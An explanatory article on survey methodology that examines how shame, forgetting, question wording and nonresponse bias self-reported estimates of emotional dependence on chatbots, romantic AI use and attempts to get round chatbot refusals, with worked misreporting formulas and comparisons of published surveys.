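# Correcting for Underreporting of Stigmatized AI Use in Safety Surveys

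## Why people may hide how they use AI, and what that does to estimates

Surveys are a main source of estimates of how many people depend emotionally on AI chatbots, use AI systems for fraud or other harm, or try to make those systems produce things their developers built them to refuse (jailbreaking). Respondents who find the behaviour shameful or risky to admit may deny it, which makes the estimates too low. Long before chatbots existed, survey researchers tried to reduce this problem by rewording questions, promising anonymity and asking people about their friends. Since the 1960s they have also devised ways of asking in which no single answer reveals whether the respondent has done the thing in question. Whether these methods could correct the figures on AI use depends on how much people underreport, and why.

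In a November 2025 poll, reported in *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults, "Have you ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot?" Only 6.4% said yes, and Verasight's summary describes such attachment as "vanishingly rare". It may be, but the 93.6% who said no include both people who never felt such a connection and people who did but preferred not to say so, and the data don't separate them. If the true share were 12.8% and half of those people denied it, the result would be the same. The margin of error of ±3.2 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled. A "connection" is also much milder than dependence, which is presumably harder to admit.

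Survey figures like these reach decision-makers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists emotional dependence among the societal risks of AI, and bases part of its account on a survey in which a third of participants reported using AI for emotional purposes in the past year. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for Virginia's legislature, quotes that result beside an American figure of 14% and recommends reintroducing bills on chatbots, though it relies more on documented cases of harm than on percentages. According to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has said that lawmakers need empirical evidence to get beyond anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The commission hopes to provide some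 of that evidence and to use it in its own enforcement. It is asking companies for the data, and Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, listed questions about usage by age group and the prevalence of sexually themed exchanges with minors. AI laboratories also rely on self-reports. When OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT, the Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 participants reported their own loneliness and emotional dependence.

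### Three reasons to give a false answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give the approved answer instead of the true one. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review, ties this bias to a norm, which is the answer respondents believe others in their group think people should give. When that answer differs from the truth, respondents weigh the consequences of breaking the norm against their dislike of lying. The review traces the bias to concerns about material consequences, social image and self-image. These three motives correspond fairly well to the uses of AI that people might want to hide.

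Admitting to some behaviour can have material consequences, such as prosecution or the loss of a benefit or job. The review's examples include drug use, benefit fraud and visa violations, and misuse of AI belongs with them. Someone who admits using a chatbot to write scam messages is confessing to a crime, while someone who admits jailbreaking one is confessing to breaking the provider's rules and could lose their account. A laboratory that surveys its own users about jailbreaking is asking them to confess to the only party that can ban them. Promises of anonymity help only if people believe them, and they may have reason to doubt them. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of the US population, and that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers find survey takers, could expose personal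 information.

People may hide how they use AI to protect their social image, fearing that others will think less of them. AI partners are the obvious case. The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey by DatingAdvice.com and the Kinsey Institute in which 61% of single adults considered it "cheating" to sext with an AI companion or fall in love with one. Turning to a chatbot out of loneliness meets milder disapproval. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that more Americans think chatbots hurt such users than help them. The split was 39% to 19%, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). This is a judgement of the chatbot rather than the person using it, so it is weaker evidence of stigma than the cheating figure.

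Even mundane uses of AI can embarrass people. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". But a lecturer in the same study would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI". Norms differ between workplaces and circles of friends, and the direction of survey bias can differ with them. If a company presses its staff to use AI, employees who don't use it have a reason to lie, and a staff survey could well overstate use.

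Self-image is the hardest of the three to deal with, because it can affect answers even when a survey is perfectly anonymous. A companion user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", with apparently no one else to turn to. Someone in that position can avoid having that thought again by answering no to a question about dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of mind "such as self-deception". If self-deception is part of dependence, some of the worst affected may also be the least able to report it, and they would not be lying in any ordinary sense.

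In practice the motives overlap. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) is an interview study of shame and guilt over AI use among computing students in North America. The researchers promised confidentiality and had trained fellow students conduct the interviews, so that no one had to admit AI use to faculty. They warn that participants may still have underreported their use. Part of the shame was about not being "real programmers", which a promise of confidentiality doesn't address.

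### Wrong figures without any shame

A low figure does not prove that people hid their AI use, because some may have forgotten it. The UK AI Security Institute's question covered a whole year, and someone who talked to a chatbot on two bad nights in February may honestly answer no in December.

People may also fail to recognise themselves in the question. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them. Seventy-four agreed that they did, but mostly rejected the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement. Participants understood dependence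 as constant use, saving effort, and handing over schoolwork, decisions and sometimes feelings. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for reasons related to companionship.

The estimate of dependence in this sample is a quarter with one wording and far lower with another, though no one was necessarily dishonest. Embarrassment may have made some respondents hold back on the emotional statements. But these respondents had just called themselves dependent, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the meaning of that word.

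Refusal to take part is a separate problem. Suppose that 5% of a population depend on a chatbot and that these people are half as likely as everyone else to accept a survey invitation. They would then make up only 2.6% of respondents, even if everyone answered truthfully. Pollsters try to correct for such gaps by weighting. Verasight, for example, weights its sample by age, race, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status. Weighting helps if dependent users differ from others on those traits, but it can't correct for dependent users being less likely to respond than other people with the same traits. An online panel could also overcount dependent users, since people who spend their days online are easy for it to reach.

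Careless answering usually inflates estimates of rare behaviour. If one respondent in fifty picks yes or no at random, about 1% of the whole sample says yes regardless of what they actually do. That is trivial for a behaviour that half the population engages in, but it is a large share of all yes answers when the true prevalence is 2% or 3%.

Indirect techniques let researchers estimate a behaviour without any respondent admitting to it, but they are meant to correct only social desirability bias. Even then, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, they don't stop people from answering falsely to protect their self-image, because respondents still know the truth about themselves. They also don't correct for errors that arise when people forget, misunderstand a badly worded question or refuse the survey. Their more complicated instructions can make careless answering worse, and the review concludes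 that they sometimes fail to improve accuracy.

### What false answers do to a percentage

Three quantities are enough to describe the damage. The prevalence, written π, is the share of the population that has really done or experienced the thing in question. A false negative is a denial by someone who did it, and the false-negative rate f is the share of doers who deny it. A false positive is a yes credited to someone who did not do it, and the false-positive rate g is the share of non-doers so counted. The survey then yields

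observed share = π(1 − f) + (1 − π)g

The left-hand term represents people who engaged in the behavior and admit it, and the right-hand term represents people who didn't but are recorded as "yes" by mistake. People who engaged in the behavior but deny it add to f, whether they forgot or lied. The formula covers only people who answered, so it excludes refusals.

Suppose 5% of people use AI in a stigmatized way, half of them deny it, and 1% of everyone else is wrongly counted as doing so. Those who admit it contribute 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, and those wrongly counted contribute 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. The survey estimate is then 3.45%, about two thirds of the true figure. More than a quarter of the people counted did not use AI this way, which is a problem for any researcher who wants to study that group further.

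A researcher who knew f and g could run the calculation backwards:

π = (observed share − g) / (1 − f − g)

The only difficulty is finding f, the share of people who engage in a behaviour but deny it, and g, the share of other people wrongly counted as engaging in it. Without them, even the direction of the error is uncertain. A survey understates the behaviour only when the people who deny it outnumber those counted by mistake, which happens only when prevalence is above g / (f + g). If half of those who engage in the behaviour deny it and 1% of others are wrongly counted, the threshold is just under 2%. At any prevalence below that, the survey overstates the behaviour.

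Some of the AI behaviours that worry safety researchers may be that rare. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million users, so Platformer put the number at 1.2 million. Suppose 0.15% is the true prevalence of some behaviour. A survey with the error rates above would give an estimate of 1.07%, about seven times the true figure, and more than nine in ten of the "yes" answers would be false. Adjusting the estimate upwards to account for shame would make it even less accurate.

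### How often people deny what they did

To measure f and g, researchers need an independent record of what each respondent did, such as a blood test or an official register. Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed studies with such records. For five socially undesirable behaviours, they report both rates under direct questioning, in which respondents say openly whether they did the thing. Between 18% and 90% of doers denied it, while between 0% and 5% of non-doers claimed it. The review describes the gap as "several orders of magnitude", which overstates the figures in its own table. Where one rate can sensibly be divided by the other, the denial rate is still roughly 16 to 29 times the false-admission rate.

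The best evidence that approval drives the errors comes from voting, which most people regard as a duty and where the errors run in the opposite direction. In studies from Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, 26% to 29% of non-voters claimed to have voted, while at most 2% of voters said they had not. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because voters who forgot would also have said they had not voted, and hardly any did. Careless clicking would not produce such a clear reversal either.

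How often people admit to something varies widely by topic. Only a fifth to a quarter of people known to have committed social security fraud admitted it, compared with 58% of people with a criminal conviction, 71% of people with a recent bankruptcy, and 87% of people who received unemployment benefits. When students were asked whether they had ever failed a class, 29% said yes, close to the true figure of 30%.

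None of the behaviours in the review's tables involves AI, so applying its findings to chatbots is a guess. The table below shows how much the estimate depends on that guess. For each of the review's five undesirable behaviours, it uses the error rates to adjust Verasight's 6.4%, giving the true prevalence if people concealed an emotional connection with a chatbot to the same degree.

| Behaviour, under direct questioning | Doers who denied it | Non-doers who claimed it | True prevalence behind an observed 6.4% |
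|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% | 1% | 6.7% |
| Smoking among female soldiers | 33% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 29% | 1% | 7.7% |
| Tax evasion by firms in Uganda | 85% | 5% | 14% |
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 90% | 0% | 64% |

The same poll result is compatible with anything from about 7% to nearly two thirds of American adults. The top of that range is absurd for chatbots, and the two bottom rows are unreliable because the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about five points. Smoking is probably the closer comparison for emotional attachment to a chatbot, because both are legal, mostly private and widely disapproved of. If they are underreported to a similar degree, Verasight's figure needs hardly any correction. Fraud committed with a chatbot's help looks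 more like tax evasion, so a direct question might miss most of the people who commit it.

In the dice game, about 4% of players cheated and about 4% said they had. But 29% of the cheaters denied it, and a similar number of honest players wrongly said they had cheated, so the errors roughly cancelled out. A survey can get the total right while being wrong about many individuals, so matching an outside total does not prove that people answered truthfully.

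Misreporting also distorts comparisons, which much AI safety research uses self-reports to make. Suppose the true prevalence of dependence rises from 5% to 6% over a year in which bad press makes it more shameful, and the share of affected people who deny it rises from 50% to 65%. If 1% of the others are still wrongly counted as dependent, the survey estimate falls from 3.45% to 3.04% even though dependence has grown. In a randomized trial, equal rates of denial in both groups only shrink the measured effect. If half of those affected deny it and 1% of the others are wrongly counted, a true difference of four points appears as about two.

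If misreporting rates differ between the groups in a trial, a survey can show an effect where none exists. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* compares survey answers with official election results from the same villages in a field experiment in Benin. Respondents overreported turning out and voting for the incumbent, and the amount of misreporting was correlated with the experimental treatment. The treatment appeared to work in the survey data, but the official results showed no effect. A trial of a chatbot that warns users against relying on it too much would run the same risk, because participants can tell from the warning which answer the researchers want.

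## What users admit when asked directly

Two American surveys taken six months apart give very different figures for how many people turn to AI for more than practical help, but they asked about very different things, and their most similar questions give much closer answers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users" in May 2026. In a November 2025 Verasight poll, only 6.4% of adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Because the questions differed, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that shame kept most such users quiet in the Verasight poll.

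### How much of the gap is wording

For the Elon survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using adults between 18 and 22 May 2026. It asked those who at least occasionally used large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, whether they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes: to amuse themselves, to share thoughts and experiences, to get advice on personal matters, for companionship when lonely, to discuss their feelings, to roleplay, or for romantic chat. Anyone who said yes to at least one counted as an AI companion user. Two thirds of this group had used AI to amuse themselves, so it includes people who use chatbots casually for fun. Some clearly didn't see themselves as companion users, including one who wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one."

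In the published figures, 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, so at least that share would have qualified without the amusement item. Dropping the item would leave between 10% and 27% of internet-using adults in the group.

YouGov put further questions to 1,000 of these users. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary of the results (2026), 36% agreed at least somewhat that they felt "emotionally connected" to one or more chatbots or other AI tools. This item is the closest match to Verasight's question. If nobody outside the group feels such a connection, then 9.7% of internet-using adults do (36% of 27%), which reduces the gap from about 20 points to about three.

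Chance alone probably doesn't explain the remainder, because at shares this small the combined margin of error is about two points. Half a year of growing chatbot use may have added some people. The format may have added more, since respondents tend to agree with statements, and "somewhat agree" is a weaker commitment than "yes". Verasight's wording also mentioned romance, which may have led people with a purely friendly attachment to answer no. Of these explanations, only the mention of romance has much to do with shame, and even then a no could be an honest answer to the question as worded.

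The table below lists Verasight's question alongside six from the Elon survey. For questions that only companion users answered, the last column shows the result multiplied by 0.27, which gives a rough share of all internet-using adults.

| Question or statement | Who answered | Said yes or agreed | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any of the seven purposes, past six months | Internet-using US adults, May 2026 | 27% | 27% |
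| "I would feel a personal loss if I could no longer interact with AI" | 1,000 companion users, May 2026 | 38% | 10% |
| "I feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool/chatbot" | The same 1,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Considers the chatbot a friend | The same 1,000 | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | The same 1,000 | 24% | 6% |
| Used AI for romantic chat, past six months | The same 1,000 | 9% | 2% |
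| "Have you ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot?" | 1,000 US adults, November 2025 | 6.4% | 6% |

The share of these Americans who use AI emotionally ranges from 2% to 27% depending on the question, which could happen even if everyone answered truthfully. Even similar-sounding questions give different results. Among the same 1,000 people, 38% said they would feel a personal loss without AI, but only 24% said they would greatly miss talking to it about personal matters.

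The choice of denominator matters too. Verasight's 6.4% is a share of all adults, including those who never use a chatbot. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey*, conducted in early September despite its title, found that 59% of 1,519 adults had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. If everyone who felt a connection was in that 59%, the rate among recent users was about 11%, or one in nine, which seems too high to call "vanishingly rare."

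British figures depend just as much on the cut-off. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They asked how often people used chatbots "for personal and emotional support", giving relationship problems and important decisions as examples. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 12% said very often, 19% occasionally, 24% very rarely and 45% never. The headline figure of 31% combines "very often" with "occasionally". Including "very rarely" would raise it to 55%. An embarrassed respondent could therefore drop out of the headline figure without denying use, by answering "very rarely" instead of "occasionally".

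Another YouGov poll offers a rough test of whether shame drives such differences. *AI Usage*, a poll of 1,082 Americans in the first days of April 2026, found that 25% had used AI to get advice on a personal matter. The Elon survey, which YouGov ran six weeks later, implies about 10%. There was a similar gap for amusement, which hardly anyone is ashamed of, with figures of 35% and about 18%. A likelier reason than shame is that the Elon question covered only six months, whereas the April poll's answer options, such as "No, but I would consider it", suggest that it asked whether people had ever used AI in these ways.

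One pair of results does look like denial of chatbot use. On 11 May 2026, Verasight asked 496 adults how chatbots had affected their loneliness and 504 how chatbots had affected their sense of social connection. Both questions offered the answer "I have never interacted with an AI chatbot". Of the adults asked about loneliness, 40.0% chose that answer (Verasight, *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*), compared with only 25.9% of those asked about social connection (Verasight, *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection*).

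The rest of the question can't change whether someone has ever used a chatbot. If the groups were random halves of one sample of 1,000, as their sizes suggest, chance would almost never produce a 14-point difference. The 40% is also the less believable figure, because 59% of adults had used a chatbot within a single month the previous autumn. Some respondents may have picked "never" to say that the question didn't apply to them. Others may have objected to the suggestion that they were lonely and that a chatbot had something to do with it. If so, the word "loneliness" led them to deny using chatbots at all, which is a much larger denial than most discussions of underreporting assume.

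### What a dependence scale counts

Researchers usually measure dependence with a scale rather than a single question. Respondents rate how far they agree with each of several statements, and the researchers average the ratings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used five statements, each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They included "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness." The second sounds odd because the researchers adapted the scale from one about dependence on other people. After a week of use, the average score was 1.45.

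Averaging several statements reduces the effect of misreading any one of them. But the result is a score, so researchers can't calculate prevalence until they choose a cut-off for dependence. Suppose a participant fully agrees that they are emotionally dependent and fully disagrees with the other four statements. Their score is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8, well below the midpoint of 3. If researchers used the midpoint as the cut-off, they would classify this participant as not dependent, even though the participant had admitted to dependence.

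Fang and colleagues did not need a cut-off because they were studying whether scores changed with different kinds of chatbot use. Their sample would also be a poor basis for estimating prevalence. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished the study, which required them to talk to ChatGPT almost every day for four weeks and let the researchers analyse the conversations. People with something to hide may well have chosen not to take part.

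The trial also used a scale of problematic use that includes a statement about having deceived "family, friends, or therapists" over the extent of one's chatbot use. Counting secrecy as a symptom seems reasonable, but the statement only works if people who lie to their therapist are honest with a researcher. Someone who hides their use from everybody will disagree with it and get a healthier score than someone who admits to hiding it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that self-reports depend on truthful answers, which participants don't always give.

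The 74 users in Milton and colleagues' study called themselves dependent but mostly rejected the statements on existing scales. Some of those statements came from the same affective dependence scale that the trial used. For four of these, the group's median answers were 2.5 for always needing chatbots to be available, 2 for needing them more than others do, and 1 both for being unable to bear losing access and for being emotionally dependent. A person who gave exactly those answers would average about 1.6, hardly more than the trial's ordinary participants after a week.

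Yet people who felt more dependent did agree more with the four statements, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So the statements put people in roughly the right order, but they are so severe that even those near the top mostly disagree. The sample came from Prolific and a newsletter for interns at Microsoft, so its 26% is not a national estimate. The severe wording would still be a problem with a better sample and a technique that removed all embarrassment, because the survey would still count only people who agree that losing a chatbot would be unbearable.

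### Trying to get round a refusal

Many people who have jailbroken a chatbot wouldn't call it that, and some have never heard the word. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, therefore left the word out of their questions. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults on Prolific, a sample chosen to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used chatbots at least weekly, and 906 of those weekly users completed the main survey and passed its quality checks.

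The survey first asked whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task", and 351 people said yes. It then asked them whether they had "ever tried to make your CA output something" that it had at first refused (CA stands for conversational agent). In response, 114 said once and 117 said several times. The survey also asked those who had tried why they did so. The first three people to test the questionnaire found the jailbreaking questions unclear, so the researchers rewrote them and tested them on four more people.

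These 231 people are 28% of the respondents whose answers the paper reports, 25% of all 906 regular users, and about two thirds of those who had noticed a refusal. If nobody who used chatbots less than weekly had tried, they represent about 9% of UK adults. Readers are most likely to repeat the 25% figure, and could easily misquote it as 25% of the public.

The approach makes admission easy. There's no shame in reporting a refusal, because it is something the chatbot did, and the follow-up sounds like a question about persistence. The motives listed were just as mild: fun or entertainment, getting the desired information, and exploring what the chatbot could do or where its limits lay. Between 120 and 129 people chose each motive, and some chose more than one. Respondents never have to confess to breaking a rule, although their answers may still be incomplete.

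But the same mildness makes the answers hard to use for estimating misuse. One respondent needed a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both count the same as a person seeking help with a crime, who could truthfully tick "to obtain desired information". If the aim is to measure how many people seek dangerous help, most of the 231 may be false positives.

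The steps also miss people. Someone who copied a ready-made prompt that worked at once would never have met a refusal, so they would not be asked about getting around one. Neither would a cautious respondent who said no at the first step. Both would appear in the data as people whose chatbot had never refused them anything.

The figures are also more than two years old. In Grosse and Ebert's screening, 36% of UK adults used chatbots at least weekly. A year and a half later, the share was about 68% in the survey by Enock and Margetts, who also recruited through Prolific. If a quarter of weekly users still tried to get round refusals, that would be 17% of adults rather than 9%. The figure could easily be lower, since people who took up chatbots late may be less curious about their limits. Chatbots' rules about what to refuse have also changed, and the number of people who try to get round refusals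 depends partly on how many encounter one.

### Romantic and sexual use

Estimates of romantic and sexual use vary even more than estimates of attachment. Of the Elon survey's companion users, 9% had ever used AI for sexual chat or roleplay, which is about 2% of internet-using adults. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, found much higher rates among Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. In their survey, 15% regularly interacted with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner, 13% often roleplayed romantically or sexually with an AI companion, 11% often used one to generate sexually explicit content, and 8% regularly masturbated while talking to one.

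Age accounts for only part of the difference. In the Elon survey, 36% of adults under 30 were companion users. Even if romantic chat were twice as common among them as among companion users generally, only 6% or 7% of that age group would have tried it in the past six months. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly, and their own earlier study, which put regular use at one in four people in their twenties. The populations and definitions differ, but with estimates ranging from about 6% to 25%, a correction for shame has no firm baseline. Careless answers may also have inflated the highest estimate.

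We can learn little from this about people who use AI to harm others. A question about generating "sexually explicit content" covers both content about an invented character, which is a private matter in most places, and sexual images of a classmate or colleague made without consent, which injure a real person and are often a crime. People who are frank about their fantasies may not be frank about harming someone. Benefit fraud, which most known offenders denied, may be a better comparison. Student cheating, which researchers have also studied with item counts, probably carries less risk than benefit fraud or harmful AI use.

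### Secrets from partners and secrets from surveys

The survey of young couples also contains the clearest evidence that people hide their use of AI. Deseret News (2026) reports that it covered 2,431 people and quotes Willoughby as saying it's "pretty clear" that the use of romantic AI companions is rising. Willoughby and colleagues report that 30% of regular users had a partner who knew nothing about their use, 11% had one who was somewhat aware, and 14% had one who was mostly aware. In total, 55% hid some or all of their use. For 69%, it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner not find out the full extent.

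These answers aren't fully consistent. If 55% were hiding something, the other 45% presumably had partners who knew everything. But among users whose partners knew at least something, only 28% said the partner knew about more than half of their use. The earlier answers imply that this figure should be well over half. Some respondents must have read the questions differently or answered without much thought. Secrecy seems common among these users, but the exact share is uncertain.

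Some of the evidence suggests that people will tell a survey what they hide from a partner. Every person in that 30% told the researchers about a habit they had kept from the person closest to them. A partner can be hurt, demand that it stop, or leave, while a survey firm has no stake in the matter. People who answered Elon's open questions also disclosed things they discussed with AI but not usually with other people, including suicidal thoughts, a bisexual orientation, and things they had done and were ashamed of. Several explained that they kept quiet to avoid worrying their families or because people would judge them, reasons that don't apply to a stranger reading an anonymous form.

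Research on chatbot users suggests that whose judgment they fear depends on how they use AI. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, and interviewed 30. Many were deeply attached to their chatbot and struggled to reconcile this with social norms. Earlier research they review found that Replika users hesitate to tell others about their chatbot after bad reactions, while ChatGPT users face accusations of laziness or dishonesty at school and work. In a survey run by her university, a student might therefore be open about an AI girlfriend but lie about using AI for her essays.

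The sample probably leaves out the most secretive users. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for fans of the two products, and people who join such groups have already told somebody about their use. To keep out bots and duplicate entries, the researchers also collected IP addresses along with social media usernames or Prolific IDs, which improves the data but gives wary users a good reason not to take part.

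Evidence about teenagers has a similar bias. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. They describe a companion as somewhere to take a secret "that feels impossible to share with another person". Users wrote about comfort, dependence, grief and guilt. They felt guilty even though they knew the companion was artificial, which suggests that some of the guilt was towards the companion. Only guilt about using a companion would give a teenager a reason to lie in a survey. The researchers had searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection can't show how common these feelings are. The users had also described their feelings in public, even if they hid them from their families.

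Some people may still tell nobody about their use, and surveys of this kind can't count them. In the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, 15% of the sample reported regular use, and 30% of those users had partners who knew nothing about it, which is 4.5% of the whole sample. The same results could come from very different true rates of regular use. If every such person answered honestly, the true rate is 15%. If half of them denied it to the survey, another 4.5% are missing and the true rate is 19.5%. If nine in ten denied it, the true rate is more than 55%.

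## Anonymity, gentler wording and rewards for honest answers

Researchers can ask people directly what they did and try to reduce denial by removing the interviewer, promising anonymity, softening the wording or rewarding honesty. Surveys of AI users already use some of these methods, so the published figures include part of the reduction in denial.

### Answering a form instead of a person

People generally admit more on a form than to another person. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, concludes that misreporting depends largely on the situation, and that people edit their answers partly to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer. According to Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions*, the review compared seven experiments on illicit drugs, and the number of people reporting drug use rose by a median of 30% when they filled in the questionnaire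 themselves. An increase of that size would turn an estimate of 5% into 6.5%.

The gain varies by topic. Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, lists increases of 8% for ever having smoked 100 cigarettes, 16% for a criminal conviction, 81% for cocaine use and 93% for the number of sexual partners. Most such comparisons can't show that the higher figure is more accurate. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* is an exception because its researchers could check university graduates' answers against records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice or a web form. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the results as evidence that people answer more truthfully without an interviewer.

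Statistics Norway ran a similar test after the 2019 local elections, checking answers against the electoral register. Kleven and Bergseteren (2023), in *Ulike innsamlingsmåter i Velgerundersøkelsen 2019*, report that 4.2% of telephone respondents falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of web respondents. Among nonvoters, the rates were about 18% by telephone and 13% on the web. The difference was no longer statistically significant at the 95% level after they adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and for people who had switched modes.

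The gaps were much larger for attitudes. High trust in the municipal council was reported by 48% of respondents by telephone but only 35% on the web. There are no records to check these answers against, so the web figure isn't necessarily right, and people listening to a list of options may also favour the last one they hear. But a question about feeling dependent on a chatbot is more like these attitude questions than like one about voting. According to *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews in the Post-COVID-19 Questionnaire Survey*, earlier studies also found that people report fewer symptoms of depression when an interviewer is involved.

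Removing the interviewer doesn't change most answers, though. *Using the Web to Collect Data on Sensitive Behaviours* compared web answers with earlier ones from Britain's national survey of sexual behaviour and found that over 90% were the same. About a third of the questions showed a significant effect, generally towards more disclosure on the web. Physical distance alone isn't enough to make answers more honest either. Roberts and Jäckle found that telephone respondents were far more likely to give socially desirable answers than people interviewed face to face.

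Surveys of AI use mostly have this gain already, because they are conducted online. Verasight, YouGov and Prolific collect answers this way, as did the surveys behind BestColleges' *6 in 10 Online Students Report Using AI, Survey Finds*. If Verasight had telephoned people instead, and the 30% effect for drugs applied to chatbots, its 6.4% figure would have been about 4.9%. Someone comparing an online poll with a telephone poll could therefore mistake a change in method for a change in behaviour.

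### Promises of anonymity

Even without an interviewer, someone receives the answers to an online form. Bursztyn and colleagues report that people seem more willing to admit drug use or tax evasion when researchers promise anonymity, though they consider the evidence limited. They also warn that the promise can backfire, because someone who saw no danger in a question may wonder why it needs so much protection, and then skip it or answer defensively. The promise is also "cheap talk", since a careless or dishonest researcher could make it just as easily. They advise researchers to mention anonymity without dwelling on it.

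Even an anonymous survey can leave doubt about whether people answered honestly. In one at the University of Chicago, reported by The Hechinger Report, 60% of 338 undergraduates said they used AI tools, while 90% believed that the average student did. The students may have been hiding their own use, but they may equally have overestimated everyone else's.

Honest answers are especially hard to get when an AI company surveys users through their accounts, because it can ban anyone who admits to jailbreaking. The company can promise not to look up who gave which answer, but it can't credibly claim that it has no way to do so. Users attached to an AI companion have broken no rule, but they might worry that the company will make the companion less affectionate if they admit the attachment.

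An outside survey firm that gives the company only totals would be easier to trust, so people would be more willing to admit stigmatized use. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with online petitions, where researchers could see how many people in each experimental group had signed but not which ones. But if the survey isn't linked to accounts, nobody can check a user's answers against their chat logs.

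### Forgiving wording

A forgiving question starts by suggesting that the behaviour is normal. A question about dependence might read, "Some people hardly think about chatbots, while others find it hard to go a day without one. In the past month, how often have you felt upset because you couldn't use one?" A question about misuse might read, "People use chatbots for many kinds of writing, including messages that bend the facts. In the past year, how often have you used one to mislead somebody for money?" Both introductions follow the advice of Bursztyn and colleagues to use fewer than 25 words and avoid moral adjectives such as "responsible".

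Experiments with forgiving wording have given mixed results. Yan lists 13 comparisons from a 1997 study of introductions such as "Almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at one time or another." The forgiving version produced more admissions in eight comparisons and fewer in five. Admissions of academic cheating rose by 31% to 68% in all three comparisons. Admissions of drug use rose by 20% in one comparison and fell by 40% in another, and admissions of shoplifting fell in both shoplifting comparisons.

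Later studies of forgiving wording had mixed results. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a forgiving introduction had no overall effect on reported use of sexual media, but it did increase reports among people who scored high on a social desirability scale. Another study found no consistent effect across four topics, including cheating on a partner and driving under the influence. In a third study, forgiving descriptions made the topic seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers.

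Where admissions do rise, some of the new ones may be false. A respondent who reads that "many people" do something may think yes is the expected answer. Vague wording adds to the problem. A salesperson who used a chatbot to polish an exaggerated advert could sincerely say yes to the misuse question above, and someone who was upset by an outage an hour before a deadline could sincerely say yes to the one on dependence.

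When a behaviour is rare, even a few false admissions can distort the estimate. Suppose that 2% of people have used a chatbot for fraud, half of them deny it, and 1% of everyone else is wrongly counted. The two errors nearly cancel out, and the survey gives 1.98%. Now suppose that gentler wording reduces denial to 40% but raises the false-positive rate to 2%. The estimate rises to 3.16%, which is further from the truth. More than four fifths of the increase comes from false admissions, though it could easily be mistaken for hidden fraud that the new wording has uncovered.

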